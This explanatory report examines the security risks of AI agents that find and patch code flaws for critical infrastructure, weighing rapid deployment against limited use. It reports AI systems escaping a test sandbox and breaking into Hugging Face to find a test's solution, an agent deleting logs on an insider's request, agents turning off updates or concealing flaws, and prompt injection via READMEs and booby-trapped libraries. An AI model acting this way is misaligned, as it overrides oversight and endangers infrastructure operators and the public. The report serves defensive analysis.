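# Security risks of AI agents that scan and patch code in critical infrastructure

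## How scanning and patching agents work, and where infrastructure would use them

A scanning and patching agent is an AI system that searches code for security flaws, writes repairs and runs tools to test them, with little or no human direction between steps. AI companies now offer such agents to the firms that build and run critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that supply essential services such as power, water, transport, health care and industrial production. An agent needs access to source code, passwords and access tokens, and sometimes the process that delivers updates to customers. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same access. A bad repair can also affect every site that installs it.

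The idea is older than today's AI models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 in which teams built programs to attack and defend specially written software. *OSS-CRS* (2026) traces the "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs flaws without human help, to that contest. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source software and added large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the final, seven teams' systems worked unattended for around 143 hours on 53 software projects, and that each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now sell products that do similar work.

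Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages, including choosing an action, executing it and observing what happened. The observation stage matters a great deal for security because whatever a file contains or a command prints goes back into the model as text and can affect the next action. The survey also grades agents by authority, from level 0 (recommendations only) to level 3 (the whole task with minimal or no human intervention). The contest systems were at level 3, while the commercial products are closer to level 2, where the agent does parts of the job alone and a person approves the critical steps.

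### Control systems, suppliers and operators

An infrastructure company uses information technology (IT) systems for email, billing and records, and operational technology (OT) systems to monitor or control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle much of the direct control. These small industrial computers read sensors and drive pumps, breakers and valves. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water and food among the sectors that use PLCs.

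The worst flaws in such devices allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that researchers at the security firm Forescout used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt a remote code execution attack from one WAGO PLC model to another. The work took hours and ended with the PLC permanently inoperable.

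Repairing a flaw like that takes two organisations. The PLC's supplier has the source code, so it writes the patch (a software change meant to remove a flaw) and releases it as an update. The operator, such as a water utility, usually has only the finished product, so it generally cannot rewrite the code. It can install the update, postpone it, or protect the device in some other way. An agent that writes patches is therefore most useful to whoever has the source code.

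### One flaw, from discovery to update

In a hypothetical example, a supplier sells a program that collects readings from PLCs at pumping stations. Each incoming message includes its own length, and the program copies that many bytes into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that they fit. An attacker who sends an overlong message can overwrite adjacent memory and perhaps take over the machine.

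The agent first needs access to the code. For Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* service, the customer installs an app on GitHub, where many firms keep their code, or provides a token that can read the repository. The agent then writes a threat model, which describes where outsiders can reach the system, what the system trusts and what is worth stealing. OpenAI's *Codex Security* starts the same way. Customers can edit the threat model in both products, which is useful because code rarely shows how an operator has deployed it.

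The agent then follows the length value from the network to the copy operation and reports a suspected flaw. Most suspicions at this stage are wrong. *Refuted by Default*, by Dragos, describes how the company used one of Anthropic's models to scan its own products, which include monitoring software that runs inside industrial control networks. One set of agents reports every plausible flaw, and a second set tries to refute each report. The second set receives only the claim, without the first agent's reasoning, because a verifier that reads a persuasive argument tends to accept it. Between 60 and 90 percent of the initial reports are rejected before a person sees them.

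A suspected flaw that has not been ruled out needs a proof of vulnerability, an input or program that shows the flaw can be triggered. The agent might write a short script that produces an overlong message, send it to a running copy of the program, and watch for a crash. Zhang and colleagues found that the contest teams combined this approach with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs. Dragos initially rated eight of ten chains of linked flaws as critical from reading the source code, but only two kept that rating after its agents attacked running copies and another agent criticised the results.

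Proving a flaw is also the first step that requires substantial control over a machine, because the agent must build and run the software. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes an agent on Google's servers that sends commands to a client program on the customer's own computer. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, is optional in this setup. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI removes any configured secrets before the agent begins work, and keeps the agent offline unless the customer decides otherwise. There is steady pressure to give agents working credentials, because they can fail without them. One Dragos run used 748 agents and confirmed nothing, because the test account could not get past a login check to the code under test. After the account was corrected,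 a repeat run confirmed 12 flaws using about a twentieth as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

The agent then writes the patch, in this case a few lines that reject any message too long for the space. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) examines a version of the contest task in which the patching system receives the full source code, the proof of vulnerability, the code that feeds inputs to the program and the scripts that test its normal functions. Sometimes the system also receives the code change that introduced the flaw. It outputs a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

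To test a patch, the agent rebuilds the program, sends the overlong message again and runs the project's own tests to check that ordinary messages still get through. If something fails, the agent tries another patch. Some contest teams also fuzzed the repaired program or asked a second model to judge the patch. Three of the seven teams also tried to patch flaws they had not managed to prove, which Zhang and colleagues consider riskier. In Anthropic's Claude Security plugin, a smaller tool that customers run themselves, a separate agent reviews each patch. The plugin delivers the patch only if the reviewing agent concludes that it fixes the one flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Otherwise, the plugin delivers a note instead.

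The finished patch usually becomes a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their security products do not apply patches automatically, and Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* likewise describes developers approving patches. What an agent can do with a patch depends partly on the permissions the customer grants. OX Security, which sells code-scanning software, offers one GitHub app that can only read code and another that can also open pull requests with fixes.

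After the merge, the supplier's build servers turn the source into a finished program. The supplier signs it with a secret key, so customers can check where it came from, and distributes it. The workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI document end before this step. The signature proves only who released the update. If a harmful patch gets through review, the supplier will sign it like any other.

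The table sets out the access an agent typically needs along the way.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it can change | Credentials within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and search the code | Source, past changes, README files, design documents | The threat model and the list of findings | A token that can read the code; a login for the model |
| Prove the flaw | Build output, logs, debugger output | Whatever the test machine allows | Test accounts, plus anything left on an unisolated machine |
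| Write and test the patch | Source, proof of vulnerability, test results | A working copy of the code | The same as for the proof |
| Propose or merge | The proposed change and the code around it | A pull request, or the main code if it may merge | A token that can write to the repository |
| Build, sign, distribute | Normally nothing | Normally nothing | Normally none; the supplier's release system holds the signing key |

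### Where an attacker could interfere

An attacker can target the material the agent reads, the model and its supplier, the agent's tools and credentials, the stored findings, the patch, or the update channel.

The material an agent reads is the easiest for an attacker to reach, because outsiders often write some of it. Prompt injection is text placed in that material so that the AI system treats it as an instruction. A talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer describes an agent that opens a GitHub issue and reads an instruction someone has planted in a comment. Anthropic warns that when its plugin runs automatically on pull requests, anyone who can add text or code to the branch under review can steer the scan, make it run that code and make it send model requests using the job's credential. The company tells customers to use this mode only where they trust everyone who can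 push code. The plugin also takes into account what a project's README states about trusted users and intended behaviour. A false statement in the notes or files a customer supplies can hide a flaw, so an attacker may not need to plant an instruction.

Customers have less insight into the model and the company that runs it. CodeMender's commands for the customer's machine come from Google's servers, so an intruder there might be able to send commands to many customers. The agent's tools and credentials raise a more familiar problem, because anyone who steals a token can use it. A personal token for Claude Security's programming interface lets its holder see and change whatever its owner can. Scanning from the command line without the Claude plugin's sandbox gives the agent the user's access to the computer. The scan also runs in automatic approval mode, in which an AI classifier, not a person,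 approves most of the agent's commands.

Stored findings list unrepaired flaws, some with working proofs, which makes them close to a set of ready-made attacks. Google Cloud keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days. Anthropic tracks findings until someone fixes them and can send notices of new ones to outside systems such as Slack. If a project's owner leaves the customer's organisation, the new owner can see the project's findings, even for code they don't have permission to open.

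A patch is a good place for an attacker to hide a new weakness because reviewers expect it to change security-sensitive code. The update channel then delivers the weakness to everyone who installs the update. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. For example, someone who breaks into a pump-controller maker's build server can add code to the next update, and every utility that installs the update also installs that code. A scanning agent adds one more trusted supplier to the supply chain.

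### Three placements

How much this matters depends on where the agent is used. The best-documented use is at software suppliers. Dragos ran its largest scan over 63 repositories in three days, tested suspected flaws on isolated copies of the systems its customers use, and fixed what it found in its normal patch cycle. The agents did not need a connection to any customer's plant. Nozomi Networks, another OT security company, has joined the same Anthropic programme. The industry's access is recent. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) described OT suppliers as still pressing for access in May 2026. Much industrial software also contains open-source code. Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) reports that Anthropic now sends flaw reports that no person has reviewed to open-source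 projects that ask for them.

A second possibility is an agent on the operator's IT network, where it could examine code the operator controls, such as a customer website or the scripts that move meter readings into the billing system. Such products exist. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports subsidised model access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, and Anthropic (2026) promises models and on-site engineers for defenders of OT. These are announcements, so they are weaker evidence than the Dragos account, which describes what an agent did and what happened to its findings.

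The third place for scanning and patching agents is next to or inside the control system, though this use remains a proposal. In joint guidance with partner agencies, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describe current practice using a standard model that divides industrial networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. LLMs typically work at the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The AI at lower levels is mostly small predictive models that spot a failing machine or an odd sensor reading. But the agencies expect suppliers to build devices with AI that can modify control functions.

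An agent that patches a PLC directly would need a route into the control network and credentials to load new software onto running equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to push data out of the control network and avoid giving AI systems persistent access to it. They also want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

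## The case for rapid deployment

AI companies, US officials and some industrial suppliers want to put scanning and patching agents to work quickly. Their programmes mostly aim the agents at suppliers' code, open-source code and systems that face the internet, and not at running PLCs. The argument for speed has four premises:

1. Attackers have AI tools comparable to the defenders' tools, or soon will.
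2. AI can find and repair flaws faster than people can.
3. Small utilities and hospitals lack the staff to keep up by hand, so without an agent many of their flaws will stay open.
4. The agents add less risk than they remove.

If all four claims are true, delay also harms people who depend on a water system or hospital whose software isn't repaired in time. The evidence for the claims is uneven. Tests and real attacks support the claim about attackers, and there is little doubt that AI finds flaws quickly. There is much less evidence that repairs reach operators, and almost none that compares the risks the agents create with the risks they remove.

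### What attackers can do with AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures hacking ability by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. In December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much tougher network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened this network and not planted a way in. The conditions still favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal using the public version of either model would first have to get around its safeguards.

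Industrial equipment used to have some protection because few people understood it. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks says in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that hackers might once have needed to get hold of a device or study its manuals before attacking it. AI shortens that work. Forescout's researchers needed only hours to move an attack from one WAGO PLC to another. In tests reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of the kind that water utilities use.

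The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Each model received information about a target and had to work out how to reach a given goal. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed only 18 to 32 percent. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded 36 percent of the time, and the best American one 5 percent. The test covered only planning, not carrying out attacks, and Frenos sells security for industrial systems. It also withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't tell whether attackers can get access to the three best ones.

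Attackers are already using AI against infrastructure. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks. The damage was limited. Sabin reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, a newspaper reported that Iran-backed hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the wider power supply. It is unclear whether AI played any part in that attack.

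Government warnings grew more urgent in the autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. On 5 December, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, dating back to at least October.

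The British agency also concluded that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. It found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, written for water utilities, similarly describes a faster pace of existing risks but no new category of threat. These findings matter for the case for rapid deployment because an agent that finds unknown flaws in source code does not fix default passwords or controllers left open to the internet.

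Supporters can reply that these warnings describe attackers with second-rate tools, and that the tools will improve. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists what the signatories asked for, including AI-powered defences that infrastructure operators can deploy. The letter is weaker evidence than the British tests because some signatories sell such defences. But those tests suggest that the prediction about rival models was roughly right, at least for OpenAI.

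### What the programmes have found and fixed

The programmes' results are easy to misread because "found" can mean several things. A model may have reported a suspected flaw, or a person may have confirmed it. The code's maintainers may have released a patch, or an operator may have installed it, and a water utility is no safer until the patch is installed.

The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the partners' software and other important software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws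 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Access has widened since then. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could run Claude Security scans on a newer model, Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals the company has vetted. They face fewer of the blocks that stop ordinary users from doing hacking-related work.

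Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public dashboard of this work (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows how the numbers fell from stage to stage as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | What has happened | Number | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | A Claude model has reported a suspected flaw | 37,966 | Nobody has reviewed most of them |
| Confirmed | An outside security firm has judged the flaw real | 6,009 | Includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers may not fix |
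| Reported | The project's maintainers have received a report | 5,087 | 3,225 of the reports skipped the outside review |
| Patched upstream | The maintainers have released a fix | 629 | Anthropic's list of individual findings shows fewer |
| Installed | Operators run the repaired version | No count | Anthropic notes that users may not have widely installed the patches |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, so the model is seldom wrong that a bug exists. It is less reliable at judging how serious a bug is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*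 (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity.

Even the number of patches is uncertain. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's list of individual findings, while the dashboard showed 629. Between September and November, the dashboard's total rose by 208, but the list gained only 15. Slow bookkeeping might explain the gap, since Anthropic had updated the list only in occasional batches, but outsiders can't check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures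 it would not explain.

Repair lags far behind discovery. In May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14 percent. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw had barely begun. By November maintainers had patched 12 percent of all reported flaws, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the later one includes minor flaws and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic also described maintainers, many of them volunteers, who asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In October Anthropic conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

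Repair goes faster when a company owns the code and can pay people to fix it. Claude Security's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These are the most encouraging results for infrastructure, because the makers of industrial equipment also own their code. But Nextgov reported that Glasswing's first partners were mainly large technology and finance firms, a selection that left out equipment hackers often target.

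Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, now includes the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, as well as Dragos, Nozomi Networks and several consultancies. These partners receive models, on-site engineers and Anthropic's research on threats. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it was unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who would pay for the computing. Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

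OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The company expanded it in June 2026, releasing its most capable defensive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describing patching as the new bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Patch the Planet is meant to relieve that bottleneck by pairing the models with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the engineers review findings so that maintainers don't have to sort through raw AI output.

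Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests and 51 filed issues across 19 projects from the first week. A pull request is only a proposed repair, so these numbers reflect an earlier stage than Anthropic's 629 patches. Trail of Bits also says GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing setup for zlib, a common data-compression library, in one day, a job that used to take skilled researchers weeks. OpenAI's Codex Security has scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 repositories, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*, but this figure, OpenAI's largest, measures activity rather than repairs.

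When Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025, it reported contributing 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. That number is small, but it counts fixes rather than suspected flaws. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, invited infrastructure operators in September 2026 to apply for free scanning. Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* that Wiz's AI examines publicly accessible websites, applications and programming interfaces, and only with the operator's permission. This kind of scanning requires much less trust than a patching agent does, because the AI looks at what any outsider can already reach. A hospital need not hand over source code or passwords, though it still has to fix whatever Wiz finds.

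### The cost of waiting

Small water utilities offer the clearest case for rapid deployment. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes water systems and gas suppliers that have struggled to update their technology, while the government has cut resources at CISA, the agency that would normally help them. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Utilities that could not manage these basics before 2026 are unlikely to manage them now without help, even if doing so would stop most attacks.

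Several programmes aim to get AI security tools to local operators and governments. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that the Trump administration began in August, connects Texas water systems with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, which provide free security and AI tools. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, asked federal agencies to make AI-enabled security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, S&P Global reports. OpenAI is training state and local defenders to use its models in a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments share information about attacks. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security companies to build its models into their tools, according to Axios. These tools could help small operators more than direct access to the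 models would, since someone else would run the agent.

Patching is already slow, even without AI helping attackers. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. A study by Action1, which sells patching software, found that the discovery and exploitation of flaws were surging even before Mythos appeared (Scroxton, 2026, *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report*).

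Suppose an attacker with an AI model can find the unchecked message length in the pumping-station program and build an attack in two weeks, while the supplier takes six weeks to write and release a patch and the utility takes another six to install it. The utility is then exposed for ten weeks. An agent that cuts the supplier's work to one week halves the exposure to five weeks. The rest depends on the utility, which would also have to install the patch within a week to eliminate the exposure.

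Faster discovery can also increase risk for a while. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, so releasing a patch helps them attack anyone who has not installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that a period in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly "presents new risks". It advises software makers to release fixes sooner and operators to shorten their testing. Shortening testing is hard in a plant that runs day and night, where an update may require a shutdown.

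### Do the agents remove more risk than they add?

Supporters have three good arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks. The first is that an agent does not create the flaws it finds. Someone else may find them anyway, and Garrity identified 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If friendly researchers keep finding the same bugs, hostile ones probably can too, so leaving a flaw undiscovered by defenders does not protect anyone.

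The second argument is that an agent can find and patch flaws without access to working infrastructure. A supplier can run the agent on an isolated copy of its product, as Dragos did, and have an engineer approve each patch. An intruder who took over that agent would have no direct route into a power station. Anthropic also argues that customers who receive only a suggested patch or a security alert have much less opportunity to steer a powerful model towards an attack than customers who can instruct it directly.

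The third argument is that infrastructure already depends on software with comparable reach. A supplier's update system can change the code at every customer's site, whether or not an AI model wrote the patch. On this view, the agent is one more trusted tool and should be compared with today's imperfect tools and tired engineers.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured whether agents lower risk overall. The programmes count flaws and patches. Measuring overall risk would require estimating how many attacks the installed patches prevented and comparing that benefit with the harm from faulty patches and from attackers who take over the agent. Some of the agents' patches are wrong, and a takeover could be rare but very damaging.

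The number of customers matters because anyone who hijacks a shared agent could damage all of them. Suppose that 200 utilities each have a 2 percent chance per year of a damaging attack through a flaw that an agent would have closed. On average, four utilities a year will suffer such an attack. Now suppose that all 200 give the same agent access to their networks and it prevents all of those attacks, but there is a 2 percent chance per year that someone hijacks it and damages every utility. The average is still four a year, so the agent has not reduced the expected damage. It has replaced scattered incidents, which neighbouring utilities can help to repair, with a small chance of a disaster that hits all of them at once.

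## The case for limited use, and the case for keeping agents out

National cyber security agencies are more cautious than the AI companies. They want defenders to use AI, but they advise organisations to limit agents to tasks where a mistake would do little harm. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the large AI companies, advises against using agents in critical infrastructure at all.

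### What the agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, sets out the agencies' view most fully. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

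The same governments favour using AI for defence. In June their Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote that attackers were already using AI and that defenders "must do the same". Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the British intelligence agency GCHQ, the parent body of one of the agencies that wrote the guidance, plans to have AI agents identifying threats to critical infrastructure within five years.

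The May guidance covers all types of agents and divides their risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. All five apply to an agent that repairs the pumping-station program described earlier.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with wide access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A patching agent would pose a similar risk if it were repairing only one program but had a token that could write to all of the supplier's repositories. An attacker who compromised one of its tools could then alter the supplier's other products, and the changes would look like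 routine repairs in the logs. The agencies recommend credentials that cover only the task at hand and expire when it ends.

Poor design and configuration can make even modest access dangerous. Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, at the start. A large scan can take days, so an agent might keep changing a repository after the supplier has withdrawn its permission. Systems may also be poorly separated. If the agent triggers crashes on a machine that shares a network with the supplier's build server, an intruder may be able to move from a disposable test copy to the program that customers will install.

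The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs patches. A company gives it broad write access to files on staff computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to and it doesn't check whether the insider is authorised to ask.

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. The agencies suggest that an agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, one told to stop the pumping-station program from crashing might remove the feature that receives the messages. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for deception, which could include concealing flaws they discover. Such concealment would be hard to notice in a scanning agent, because a report that leaves out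 a flaw looks just like a report on sound code.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. If one agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, and the agents that write and test the repair accept the report, they may rewrite code that worked. Agents may also download software packages as they work, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a real one. The agencies recommend having agents check one another's output, as Dragos does, but also warn that a single compromised agent can mislead others that trust it.

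If an update stops the pumps, the supplier needs to know which agent made the change, why, and who approved it. The agents' logs may be enormous and repetitive, and running the agent again may not help, because the same instructions can produce different actions. The agencies want agents to be unable to alter their own logs, and organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for errors.

### Scanning is easier to accept than acting

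The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from 2026, is more encouraging about scanning. It recommends using AI to find flaws in source code that older pattern-matching tools miss, work out how several minor weaknesses could combine into a serious attack, and decide which patches are most urgent. In one example, an AI tool finds that a new feature stores users' input without checking it properly, and the organisation corrects the code before release.

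The directorate is much stricter about letting AI act. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and require a person to approve any action that has a high impact or changes a system's state. It also warns against poorly governed connections that let AI start actions in operational environments. Buyers should test a tool on their own systems and ask the vendor for measured results from real operations, though few vendors of patching agents could supply them today.

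The two Australian publications are not fully consistent. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* approvingly describes a model with "relatively broad permissions" that studies a company's system design, user accounts and known weaknesses, which is a sensitive task. The directorate seems to worry more about what an AI system can change than about what it can read. But reading is also risky, because an attacker could steal the findings.

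According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in July, with the usual safeguards off, when the models exploited an unknown flaw and got out of their test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the solution to the test. The directorate still described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy only as confidence grows. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should have more freedom, but they don't set a pass mark, so two companies could follow the same advice and reach very different levels of autonomy.

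### Could patching a control system count as low-risk?

The agencies ask organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, but do not list the tasks they consider low-risk. Installing new software on a working PLC does badly on impact and reversibility. It changes the state of a device that controls physical equipment, and it may require a restart. The agencies name system resets as an action that a person should approve first. An operator may be able to reload the old software, but that won't undo a sewage spill that happened in the meantime. Forescout's attack on the WAGO PLC showed that software alone can permanently disable a controller.

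Guidance written specifically for OT takes a similar position. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, is voluntary and does not forbid AI from changing control systems. But it recommends keeping a person involved in active control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI updates the logic that runs a process, it asks for safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person can step in.

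They also advise operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. If not, operators should try the AI on test equipment, then on realistic copies that include actual hardware, and only then in production. Staff need to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, which means keeping up the skills to run the plant without AI. Operators should also press suppliers to say where a product contains AI and to let the operator turn it off.

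All of this is possible for a patching agent, but it would take a lot of work. The document's most detailed example is a far simpler system, a predictive model that estimates when a generator will need maintenance and can read data from the control system but cannot change anything. A small water utility that struggles with basic security is unlikely to have a realistic copy of its plant for testing an agent.

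An agent that only drafts patches at the supplier could reasonably count as low-risk if it works on an isolated copy and an engineer can reject the draft, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. Merging the patch and releasing the update would not be low-risk, because a mistake would then reach every customer. But even a draft is meant to end up in a control system, where an error missed by both the engineer and the supplier's tests could do serious harm. The classification therefore depends on how good the review and testing are, as well as on what the agent can do.

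Current practice is close to what the agencies recommend. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, describes most real systems of this kind in critical infrastructure as tightly constrained. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security company Flashpoint suggesting that only 25 percent of security teams had actively deployed AI and that many were worried about the effects of agents.

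### AI Now's case against using agents

AI Now published its argument in July 2026, along with an experiment by its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. In the experiment, a booby-trapped open-source library made Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents run an attacker's program during a security review. The institute concludes much more than that these agents had a bug.

AI Now argues that language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. A model receives both its user's request and the contents of a file as text, and has to work out which parts to obey. Developers can train it to reject suspicious instructions, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model obeys it. AI Now therefore believes that no improvement to the model will remove the weakness. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, agrees. He told ITPro, in *The agents you use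 to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, that the problem was "a structural property of how these agents work", since the same attack had succeeded against four models from two companies. In the same article, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepted the finding but said it should not rule out AI for defence.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* argues that restricting what an untrusted agent can do defeats the purpose of using it. An agent needs to run commands to prove a flaw or test a patch, and an attacker can use the same ability. Without it, the agent can no longer do much of the useful work. Requiring a person to approve every command means that someone has to watch the agent, which is the labour it was supposed to save. The brief does not consider a sandbox a solution either, because sandboxes have flaws and an attacker who can run code inside one can look for a way out.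 The experiment it reports did not attempt such an escape.

Those who would keep agents out also expect human approval to fail under pressure. People tend to trust automated recommendations, and those who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them carefully. Developers with no security training might not recognise an attack even if they read every request. If approval becomes a formality, the agent can in effect run anything.

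From this AI Now derives a rule. An organisation should not let an agent read untrusted material if any one of these is also true:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
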